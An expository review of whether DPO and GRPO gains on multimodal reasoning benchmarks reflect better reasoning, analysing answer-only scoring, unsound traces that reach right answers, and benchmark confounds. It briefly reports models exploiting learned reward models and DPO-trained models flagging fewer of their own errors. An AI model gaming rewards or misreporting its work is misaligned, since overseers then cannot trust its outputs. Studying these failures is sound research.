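# Whether preference-optimization gains on multimodal reasoning benchmarks can be trusted when the reasoning is not checked

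## What a benchmark gain measures and how this training produces one

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Given a question about a chart, photograph or geometry diagram, many such models write out reasoning, called a trace or chain of thought, before answering. Developers often try to improve this reasoning with preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, or with a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards responses whose final answer is right. Both methods can raise scores on multimodal reasoning benchmarks. But those scores measure how often the final answer is right, and the training usually favors responses on the same basis, so a higher score does not show that the reasoning has also improved.

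### From a response to a score

Two benchmarks appear throughout this literature. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,141 mathematical questions about images, drawn from 31 datasets. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks across 30 subjects. Both measure accuracy, the share of questions for which a model's final answer matches a reference answer.

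One MathVista question shows a table of the laps a racing driver drove on five days (53, 53, 53, 55 and 55) and asks for the mode, the number that occurs most often. Evaluators send the model the question with an instruction about the form of the answer, and the model writes a response of any length. A second language model, GPT-4, then copies the short answer out of that response, and a program puts it into a standard format and compares it with the reference answer, 53. Lu and colleagues tried the copying step on 200 examples, and it worked more than 99.5% of the time. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues used text-matching rules designed to keep intermediate reasoning and calculations from interfering with the match. The scoring thus ignores the reasoning trace by design, so it takes few resources and anyone can repeat it.

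In the laps question, the median of the five numbers (the middle one when they are in order) is also 53. A model that computes the median instead of the mode therefore gets the same mark as one that computes the mode correctly.

Right answers with flawed reasoning are not rare. On one geometry question, Google's chatbot Bard gave the right answer, 12, after misreading the figure and applying the law of cosines where the problem called for the properties of an isosceles triangle. Lu and colleagues had crowd workers review 250 of Bard's responses. In 8.1% of them the answer was right but the explanation was entirely wrong, and in another 6.8% the explanation was partly wrong despite a right answer. Bard's accuracy on the benchmark was 34.8%, so if those 250 responses were typical, about two in five of its right answers came with a flawed explanation. This estimate is rough because it comes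 from one 2023 model and reviewers with no special training in mathematics, but it is too large to be explained by a few unusual questions.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference optimization starts from pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. People can choose which is which, or, if the question has a known answer, a program can mark responses with the right final answer as preferred and the others as rejected. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a program this way in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, for a method they named Mixed Preference Optimization.

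The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods first fitted a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer, and then trained the language model to score well on it without straying too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best solution to this second problem has a known form, and that one can turn the formula around to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. One term in the result is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a question and cancels when one subtracts the two rewards. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

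$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \quad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here x is the question with its image, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The model in training, π_θ, assigns each response a probability, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratios ρ_w and ρ_l therefore measure how much more likely each response has become since training began. β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. The logistic function σ maps β times the difference between log ρ_w and log ρ_l to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

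At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

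The formula does not distinguish the reasoning trace from the answer. It uses the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Training therefore pushes up the probability of a false sentence in a preferred response just as it does for the true sentences around it.

### RLVR and the GRPO advantage

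The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models in which a function that checks the answer takes the place of the reward model. The usual algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which expresses how much better a response did than the others in its group:

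$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes five responses to the laps question and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| What the trace does | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts that 53 occurs three times | 53 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Takes the mode to be the middle value | 53 | 1 | +1.22 |
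| Takes the mode to be the largest value | 55 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Takes the mode to be the average | 53.8 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Counts correctly that 53 is most frequent, then slips | 55 | 0 | −0.82 |

GRPO raises the probability of every token in the first two responses and lowers it in the other three. This reinforces the confusion of mode with median as much as the correct count, and it makes the last response's correct count less likely along with its slip. GRPO keeps updates small by capping how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference model. If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question affects the model only through that penalty.

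Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) used groups of five responses in *Faithful GRPO* to train models on spatial questions about images. Half of the reward was for the right answer and half for putting the trace and the answer between the required tags. If all five responses above had the right format, the correct ones would get 1 and the incorrect ones 0.5, instead of 1 and 0. The advantages would be the same, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

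A reward like this is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and sometimes on format. A process reward depends on the quality of the trace. *DeepSeekMath* describes both. In its process version, a process reward model trained for the task scores each step of the trace, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A good process reward model would give a low score to the step that defines the mode as the middle value. One can also prompt a general language model to grade the whole trace, and a model used this way is called a model judge.

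Developers have had a reason to prefer rule-based rewards, even though they are cruder. DeepSeek trained the text model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, because it had seen models exploit errors in learned reward models during large-scale training, whether the reward models scored outcomes or steps. A program that compares a model's numerical answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit, but it doesn't check the reasoning that led to the answer.

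DPO also leaves the reasoning unchecked when its pairs are chosen by whether the final answer is correct. From the table above, a pipeline could well pick the median response as the preferred one and the response that counts correctly and then slips as the rejected one. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs collected before training, whereas GRPO draws fresh responses from the model as it changes. This difference affects accuracy, at least. *DeepSeekMath* compared stored and fresh samples using a simpler method, fine-tuning on responses with right answers, in a small model of 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy was similar early in training, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later.

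The difference between sampling new responses, as GRPO does, and training on fixed pairs, as DPO does here, may affect traces too. If a model starts to write answers that have little to do with its traces halfway through training, GRPO will sample such responses and reward those that happen to be right, making them more likely. DPO on fixed pairs can directly reinforce only what the stored responses already contain, though its effect on other responses is harder to predict. Most audits of traces since 2025 concern RLVR. They are relevant to DPO because neither method checks the reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how fast or how far traces deteriorate under DPO.

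### Four things "good reasoning" can mean

A trace can be good or bad in at least four ways, and a model can improve in one while getting worse in another.

Consistency means that the trace supports the final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a response whose trace derives X = −11 but whose boxed answer is 10. An outcome reward would give it full credit because 10 is correct. In an example from Kancheti and colleagues, the reasoning leads to "lamp", but the model answers "box", which is the correct answer.

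A trace is visually grounded if what it says about the image is true. The lamp response also fails on grounding, since only a third of its sentences fit the picture by the source paper's scoring. If a model misreads a picture and answers in line with its misreading, its trace is consistent with its answer but not grounded. The consistency check that Kancheti and colleagues use would pass that response, because the judge is given only text.

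A trace has step validity if each step follows from what comes before it. The response that takes the mode to be the middle value is visually grounded because it reads the table correctly, and consistent because its reasoning supports its answer, but it lacks step validity because it is wrong about what a mode is. A trace is sound if it is consistent, visually grounded and valid at each step.

Causal faithfulness, meaning that the written trace determines the answer, is harder to establish. A model might settle on an answer from a cue in the question's wording and then write a flawless derivation that arrives there. Reading the trace would not reveal this. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Inconsistency between a trace and its answer does provide some evidence, since the derivation of −11 in the first example did not produce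 the answer 10. But a trace that agrees with its answer may still have played no part in producing it.

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. *Faithful GRPO*, for example, uses "faithful" to mean consistent and grounded, as scored by model judges, rather than causally faithful. The judges' scores are themselves only a proxy for consistency and grounding.

### Rival explanations of a gain

If accuracy on a multimodal benchmark rises by a few points after training, better reasoning is one possible explanation, but there are at least five others.

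A benchmark gain may come simply from better perception. Yue and colleagues had experts identify the root causes of 150 errors that GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 multimodal model, made on MMMU. The experts attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to flawed reasoning. These categories are partly conventional, since a misread technical diagram counted as missing knowledge if the model lacked specialist training. Still, on these figures, a model could improve a good deal on a "reasoning" benchmark by reading images more accurately, without reasoning any better.

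Some of a benchmark gain may come from format, which is easy to overlook. When the MMMU scoring rules find no valid answer in a response to a multiple-choice question, an option is picked at random, and 94% of the questions are multiple-choice. The random pick is right about a quarter of the time. If a model fails to state a choice on a tenth of these questions, but would get half of them right if it did, teaching it to end with a clear answer adds 2.5 points to its multiple-choice score without improving its ability to solve the problems. Preference training often encourages clear answers. Wang and colleagues put responses without a clear final answer on the rejected side of their pairs, and half of the reward in Kancheti and colleagues' runs was for format. Faulty extraction seems to matter little for strong models (it accounted for 1% of the GPT-4V errors), but a weaker model may have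 more to gain from training on format.

A third candidate is the text shortcut, in which a model answers from the words alone and bypasses the skill the question is meant to test. Without any image, GPT-4 reached 29.2% on MathVista, where random guessing gives 17.9%. Always giving the most frequent answer of the relevant type gives 26.3%, so most of GPT-4's margin over random guessing requires no understanding of the question. On MMMU's validation questions, GPT-4 scored 34.9% without images, compared with 22.1% for random guessing and 26.8% for the most frequent answer. GPT-4 had no special preparation for either benchmark. Training on thousands of similar questions could raise accuracy by teaching a model which answers tend to go with which wordings.

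Memorised questions also raise scores. MathVista draws on 31 datasets, 28 of which existed before it, so some of its questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. For this reason, Lu and colleagues withheld the answers to the 5,141 questions in the full test set. However, their main comparison of models uses a separate set of 1,000 development questions, whose answers were not withheld. MMMU's collectors were told to prefer questions whose answers were not printed alongside them, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

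The last possible explanation for a gain is chance. On 1,000 questions, a model with accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but if exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference is still about 1.4 points. A two-point gain on one benchmark of that size could easily be noise, even before accounting for randomness in how a model samples its responses or a developer's choice of which checkpoint to report.

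Some of these explanations discredit a gain more than others. A gain from chance or memorisation would not carry over to new questions, and a gain from a text shortcut carries over only as long as new questions share the same regularities. Clearer formatting is useful but is not reasoning, while better perception is a real ability. Reasoning, in the sense of the computation that leads to the answer, can also improve without the improvement appearing in the text the model writes. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly, including new ones, without this being evidence that its traces have become more consistent, better grounded, more valid or more faithful.

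## Published gains from preference optimization

Wang and colleagues developed Mixed Preference Optimization in November 2024 because many open multimodal models answered less accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first. Their starting model, InternVL2-8B, got 58.3% of MathVista questions right when prompted for the answer alone and 56.8% when prompted to reason. They blamed supervised fine-tuning, the usual earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict each next token of a good response. During that stage the model continues from correct text, but in use it continues from its own text, and mistakes can build up over a long trace. Preference training uses responses that the model wrote itself, so it might correct the problem. After this training, InternVL2-8B scored 67.0% with reasoning, about the same as a model from the same family ten times its size.

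### Two kinds of preference pair

The training set, MMPR, contains about 2.5 million response pairs from questions with known answers. InternVL2 models wrote up to 32 responses to each question, and a program paired them by final answer alone, making up to 15 pairs per question. Preferred responses averaged 300 tokens and rejected ones 350, so length may have given the model an unintended cue.

Wang and colleagues print one of these pairs as an example. The question asks why a person might have a teddy bear with a ribbon, a pack of colored pencils and a patterned blanket. The reference answer, B, is that the bear was a gift and the person has the pencils as a fan of art. Option C is that the person is a child who likes playing with teddy bears and drawing. The preferred response rejects C because it doesn't account for the blanket, but calls B plausible even though B doesn't account for the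 blanket either. The deciding step is therefore invalid, and the response became the preferred one because it ends in "B". We can't tell from one example how many of the 2.5 million pairs are this weak, but the program had no way to filter such pairs out.

About 750,000 more pairs come from questions without a clear reference answer. The model first writes a response with the image as input. The pipeline then keeps the first half of that response and has the model finish it without the image. It labels the original response as preferred and the new one as rejected, on the assumption that the model will hallucinate more without the image.

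These pairs favor text that uses the image. When Wang and colleagues put such completions into an existing hallucination dataset and trained on it, the share of InternVL2-8B's responses with hallucinated objects fell from 18.4% to 7.6% on a standard test. A more resource-intensive method that checks each claim separately reached 7.3%. But Wang and colleagues' method does not verify any step of a response, and the preferred version can itself contain errors about the image. Both versions also share their first half, so its contribution cancels when the DPO loss subtracts one log ratio from the other, and the loss provides no information about whether that half was good.

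### A loss in three parts

Plain DPO's loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Doubling the first and halving the second gives the same loss as halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth. Wang and colleagues found that in practice both probabilities fell. After plain DPO, 16.4% of the model's responses were gibberish or repetition from which no program could extract an answer.

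They therefore combined three losses. In the notation used for DPO above,

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(-(\beta\log\rho_l - \delta)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The quality loss applies to each response separately. It pushes the preferred response's reward above δ, a running average of past rewards, and the rejected response's reward below it. The generation loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, averaged over its |y_w| tokens, and it keeps that response's probability from collapsing. With all three losses, unusable responses fell to 0.3%. But the generation loss also trains the model to imitate the whole preferred response, including the bad argument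 about the blanket.

Wang and colleagues trained models with these losses on the training questions of M3CoT, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that take several steps of scientific, mathematical or commonsense reasoning. Plain DPO raised accuracy without written reasoning from 59.3% to 75.8%, but with reasoning the model reached only 72.7%. The three-part loss gave 77.7% without reasoning and 79.1% with it. Its 6.4-point advantage with reasoning may have come largely from more responses reaching an answer at all. If plain DPO also spoiled 16.4% of responses on this benchmark, repairing those would be more than enough to explain the difference.

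### How much of the gain needs written reasoning

The published gain on MathVista, from 58.3% to 67.0%, compares direct answers before training with reasoned answers after it. A chart in the paper shows reasoning only 1.7 points above direct answering in the trained model, which would put direct answering at 65.3%. The paper's results table gives 64.5% instead. The table also includes a model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses alone.

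| InternVL2-8B | MathVista, direct | MathVista, with reasoning | M3CoT, direct | M3CoT, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.7 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Mixed Preference Optimization | 64.5 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 79.2 |

Direct answering improved by 6.2 points on MathVista, so about 70% of the published 8.7-point gain appears even when the model writes no reasoning. On M3CoT, the share is 90%. When the model wrote out its reasoning both before and after training, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on MathVista and 22.2 on M3CoT, about four points more than direct answering gained on each. Those four points depend on writing a reasoning trace. They are valuable because writing out the reasoning used to lower the model's scores and now raises them, but some of them could come from the model ending its traces properly rather than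 reasoning better.

The gain in direct answering is harder to interpret. Training on written solutions may have improved the computation the model does before it writes anything. The model may also have become better at reading images, or more familiar with the kinds of question in the training set, MMPR. Familiarity is a serious possibility for M3CoT, which was one of MMPR's sources.

Supervised fine-tuning alone produced 7.4 of the 10.2 points gained on MathVista with reasoning. The rejected responses and the extra losses added the other 2.8 points, which is not far above what sampling error could produce on 1,000 questions. On M3CoT, however, they added 11.4 points.

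There was little sign of a general improvement in mathematical reasoning. On text-only tests, the trained model went from 75.6% to 75.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 39.5% to 40.4% on the harder MATH benchmark. It improved more at applying theorems, from 15.6% to 20.8%, and at following instructions, from 52.3% to 56.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in following instructions to rejecting responses that ignored them. These results don't rule out better visual reasoning, because a model trained on questions about images could improve at those without improving at text problems. Wang and colleagues printed a few reasoning traces from before and after training but did not measure how many were sound.

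The same group used the method again for InternVL3.5, a family of open models released in August 2025, this time before reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, trained on about 200,000 pairs from a later version of MMPR, then used a relative of GRPO on about 70,000 questions. They chose this order because several models can share the same stored responses, and a model prepared this way needs fewer steps of compute-intensive online training. They filtered reasoning traces for clarity, redundancy and formatting at an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 78.4% on MathVista, compared with 71.6% for its predecessor, but it also had new fine-tuning data, so the difference can't be credited to preference optimization alone.

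### Pairs from known answers and from image regions

In *From Answers to Rationales*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated preferred responses by giving the model the correct answer and asking why it was correct. They generated rejected responses the same way, but presented a wrong answer as correct and added a distorted image. A filter checked that the last step contained the supplied answer and discarded preferred responses that repeated themselves.

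One of their geometry questions asks for a length whose correct value is 4. When the model is given this answer, it writes a short, valid argument from similar triangles. When it is told that the answer is 5, it derives 5.5 and states that this matches 5. Knowing the answer can help a model find a sound derivation, but it can also lead the model to cover up a gap, and the filter cannot distinguish between these cases in preferred responses.

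Two rounds of DPO, each on 6,000 such pairs, raised another open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 60.0% to 66.3% on MathVista and from 61.7% to 65.9% on M3CoT. Tan and colleagues also ran one round of DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers without any reasoning. This raised MathVista accuracy to 62.9%, compared with 64.7% after one round on the full pairs, so most of the first-round gain (2.9 of 4.7 points) did not require reasoning in the training data. On M3CoT, the same answer-only training cut accuracy to 45.8%, while the full pairs raised it to 64.0%. A gain on M3CoT is therefore better evidence that the training responses taught the model something beyond the answer, but not that the model's new reasoning traces are sound. Tan and colleagues examined those traces only through examples.

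*Unsupervised Visual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a region of the image as the intermediate reasoning step. In its method, UV-CoT, a model proposes several boxes around parts of the image and answers the question using each one. A second model scores the answers, and the box that led to the better answer is preferred. The score also includes how well the next step goes, and the loss requires a larger margin for pairs whose scores differ more.

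UV-CoT, trained on 249,000 preference pairs, beat a model trained on 376,000 examples with human-drawn boxes by 1.3 points on a test of reading text in images and by 1.6 points on a test of spatial relations. The boxes UV-CoT chooses are easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning, because one can compare them with the part of the image that contains the evidence, but the training signal does not include that comparison. The model receives the whole image as well as the cropped region, so it can answer correctly even when its box is useless. GPT-4o grades the answers in the main comparisons.

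### Pairs that target the trace

Answer matching can never produce a pair in which both responses are right but one reasons badly. *CoME* (2026), on training a mobile agent, builds such pairs when all sampled responses are correct, preferring the one with the highest reasoning score and rejecting one that reached the right result through invalid steps. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes earlier work on pairs where both traces are wrong but the preferred one contains fewer mistakes. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) gives each trace a combined quality score and pairs two traces only if their scores differ by a set margin.

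Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, split each response into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows. Models grade the description for visual accuracy and the reasoning for logical coherence, and check both against estimated depth in the image. Whichever part differs more between the two responses in a preference pair gets more weight in the loss. The method outperformed standard DPO by an average of 4.1% on qualitative spatial tasks and 9.0% on quantitative ones. Training on better-chosen reasoning traces can help a model answer, but these benchmark results don't measure how many of the reasoning traces the model then generates are sound.

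Two papers measured hallucination in reasoning traces and answers separately, using CHAIR, a metric that compares the objects a text mentions with those in the image. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to image descriptions by two multimodal reasoning models before any preference training. Answers usually mentioned an absent object when the trace did, and almost never when it didn't. They call this a causal analysis, but they sorted existing outputs rather than altering the traces, so a confusing image could have caused both errors.

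Fang and colleagues then had a stronger model correct the traces sentence by sentence, with the image and the reference answer in view. The corrected traces were preferred, and the rejected ones were the originals and traces that the model wrote from partly masked images or under misleading prompts. One of their models, Orsta-R1, hallucinated objects in 40.7% of its descriptions before training and 35.3% after. Training without the loss that compares traces alone gave 37.3%, and training without the ordinary DPO loss on the whole response gave 39.7%, so comparing whole responses mattered more. These differences are only suggestive, because the test used 300 images and the standard error of a single score is nearly three points.

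In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly auditing a DPO-trained multimodal reasoning model. They studied OPA-DPO, an existing method that trains on whole responses, and tracked the reasoning trace and the answer separately. During training, the model's preference for the better response grew faster on the answer than on the trace. They also trained a variant on pairs that differed only in the answer. Because the shared trace cancels in the DPO loss, this variant learned from answers alone, yet it hallucinated about as often as the model trained on whole responses. After OPA-DPO, traces still contained hallucinated objects more often than answers did.

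This is good evidence that whole-response DPO can get most of its measured benefit from the answers. But the task was describing images rather than solving problems, and CHAIR does not measure logical correctness. If the traces were longer than the answers, they also had more chances to mention an absent object.

To make the trace matter, Kong and colleagues added a loss that holds the preferred answer a_w fixed and compares its probability after a good trace c_w and after a damaged one c_l:

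$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_l)}\right]\right)$$

Good traces come from a search in which a model scores candidates for visual consistency, logic and a correct answer. The method makes damaged traces by deleting the 20% of tokens that attend most to the image from ordinary traces. A model that ignores its trace when answering does badly on this loss, because damaging the trace doesn't affect its answer. The loss therefore comes closer than answer matching to rewarding causal faithfulness.

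On MM-Eureka, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects fell from 34.0% to 21.3%, compared with 29.0% for OPA-DPO. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But a trace missing a fifth of its tokens is visibly broken, so a model could learn to reject broken text without learning to reject fluent false statements. Kong and colleagues suggest adding subtler logical errors in future work.

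Scores for trace quality can also improve when the reasoning does not. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) used DPO to raise several measures of faithfulness and examined individual traces. One measure penalizes a trace for revealing the decisive fact early, even if its logic is correct. In eight cases where only one faithfulness measure improved, DPO had mainly shortened the traces, from 899 to 730 characters on average, and kept the same core reasoning. Some traces that improved on several measures became more consistent with their answers. But four of 15 such traces led to wrong answers, although the model was originally right about 89% of the time.

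### More right answers, fewer admitted errors

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, tested whether a model can recognize its own mistakes, another thing accuracy does not measure. Their experiments were text-only and used Llama 3.1 8B and GSM8K. They trained one model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. After it solved a problem, they asked it to check its answer and mark it pass or fail.

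After training, the model's accuracy on 350 test questions rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of its wrong answers that it flagged fell from 67.8% to 44.7%. The original model flagged 40 of its 59 errors, while the trained model flagged 21 of its 47. The number of unflagged errors therefore rose from 19 to 26, even though total errors fell.

Training may have removed the errors that were easiest to spot, but that would explain only part of the drop. Even if the model had previously flagged all 12 errors that disappeared, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. The fall in flagged errors is also more than twice its standard error, whereas the accuracy gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

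A second model was trained on verdicts instead of solutions, with correct verdicts preferred, and even this training made it more inclined to approve its own work. It wrongly rejected only 4.3% of its right answers, down from 13.4%, but it also flagged only 46.3% of its wrong ones.

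## What theory says about rewarding only the answer

DPO and GRPO are practical ways to approximately maximize reward without moving too far from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution, which shows what perfect training would do to reasoning traces when the reward depends only on the final answer. Most of the theory below concerns text models or abstract decision problems, but the central derivation also holds for multimodal models because the image is part of the question x.

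### The ideal optimum

Split each response into a trace z and an answer a, and let r(a) be the reward. The goal is to find the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes divergence from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the log ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the starting model's, averaged over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

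*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof of the solution. It treats the probability of every possible response as a separate variable, requires the probabilities to sum to 1, and sets the derivative for each one to zero. With λ as the constant that enforces the sum, this gives

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(z,a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(z,a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid x)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

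where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Ideal training thus multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its answer. To get the distribution of traces for a given answer, divide by the total probability of that answer. The factor appears above and below the line, so it cancels:

$$\pi^*(z\mid a,x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a\mid x)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid a,x)$$

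Suppose that when the starting model answers 53 to the laps question, it reaches that answer by counting correctly 60% of the time and by taking the middle value 40% of the time. The ideal trained model answers 53 more often, but the ratio of correct counting to taking the middle value is still 60 to 40. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes this optimum for RLVR with rewards of 1 and 0. At any β, the optimum multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). As β shrinks, the probabilities of the right responses approach their starting values, rescaled to sum to 1.

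Sound traces still become more common overall, because they lead to right answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes an identity that covers any trait g of a response. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

A trait becomes more common during training if the starting model's responses with that trait tend to earn high reward. Sound reasoning tends to earn high reward, but so does unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer.

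At the optimum, a trace that leads to a wrong answer also becomes a worse guide to what the model will answer. Training multiplies the odds of writing the right answer after any trace by the same factor, e^(1/β). For example, the trace from *Prioritizing the Best* derives −11 when the right answer is 10. If the starting model ends that trace with 10 one time in 100 and the factor is nine, the ideal trained model does so one time in 12. The share of right answers that come from inconsistent responses stays the same.

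DPO on pairs of right and wrong responses has the same gap. Write h(y) for β times the log of how much more likely response y has become since training began. If y₁ is right and sound, y₂ is right and unsound, and y₃ is wrong, the loss on the two possible pairs is

$$-\log\sigma\big(h(y_1)-h(y_3)\big) - \log\sigma\big(h(y_2)-h(y_3)\big)$$

No term in the loss contains h(y₁) − h(y₂), and swapping the two right responses leaves the loss unchanged. Unlike the ideal, DPO has no finite optimum when the right response is preferred in every pair, because widening the gap between right and wrong responses always lowers the loss a little further. The final odds therefore depend on when training stops.

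### A two-question example

A hypothetical benchmark has one easy question and one hard question. Before training, the model gets the easy one right 90% of the time, and 5% of those right answers have unsound traces. It gets the hard one right 25% of the time, and 80% of those right answers have unsound traces. Ideal training with a β of about 0.46 multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine on both questions.

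| Share of responses (%, rounded) | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90.0 | 98.8 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 86.9 |
| Right answer, sound trace | 85.5 | 93.8 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 45.3 | 54.4 |
| Right answer, unsound trace | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 12.3 | 32.5 |

Accuracy rises by 29.4 points, but right answers with sound traces rise by only 9.2 points. On each question, the gain in right answers with sound traces equals the accuracy gain times the share of right answers that had sound traces to begin with. Most of the accuracy gain comes from the hard question, where that share is only one in five.

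The size of the gap depends on that assumption. If 20% of the right answers to the hard question had unsound traces instead of 80%, sound answers would rise by 24.2 points, and the benchmark would show the same accuracy gain. Interpreting a gain therefore requires knowing what share of the model's right answers were sound on the questions where it improved, and published scores don't include this.

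In the example, the share of right answers with sound traces, pooled across both questions, falls from 79% to 63% because the hard question supplies more of the right answers after training. The share does not change on either question. An auditor who sampled right answers before and after training could conclude that it had damaged the model's reasoning, but comparing the results for each question would show no such damage.

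Rewarding the trace too would change the result. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) extends GRPO with a learned reward that ranks the traces that reach right answers. In the example, an extra half point for sound traces would triple their odds against unsound ones, raising their share of right answers on the hard question from 20% to 43%. This assumes that the reward identifies sound traces perfectly, and a learned reward does not.

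### Why real training departs from the ideal

The derivation treats a model as if it could adjust its responses to one question without affecting its responses to any other. A model trained that way would gain nothing on new questions, so any real gain on a benchmark the model has not trained on must come from parameters that many questions share. The derivation does not cover how training changes those parameters.

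Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe this sharing for text-only RLVR. If training rewards trace j, the log probability of trace i changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(\tau_i) \approx \eta\,A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j$$

Here η is the learning rate, A_j is the advantage of trace j, and U is the direction in which the parameters must move to make a trace more likely. Making one trace more likely also makes another more likely if their directions are similar. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this coupling was much stronger between correct solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods.

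If similar coupling exists between questions, it could favor sound reasoning. Rewarding a valid method on easy questions would also make it more likely on hard ones, while an error that happens to give the right answer to one question would not be reinforced by rewards on the others. Wen and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for GRPO, assuming that valid traces reach right answers more often than invalid ones. But coupling would also reinforce a text shortcut that works on many questions.

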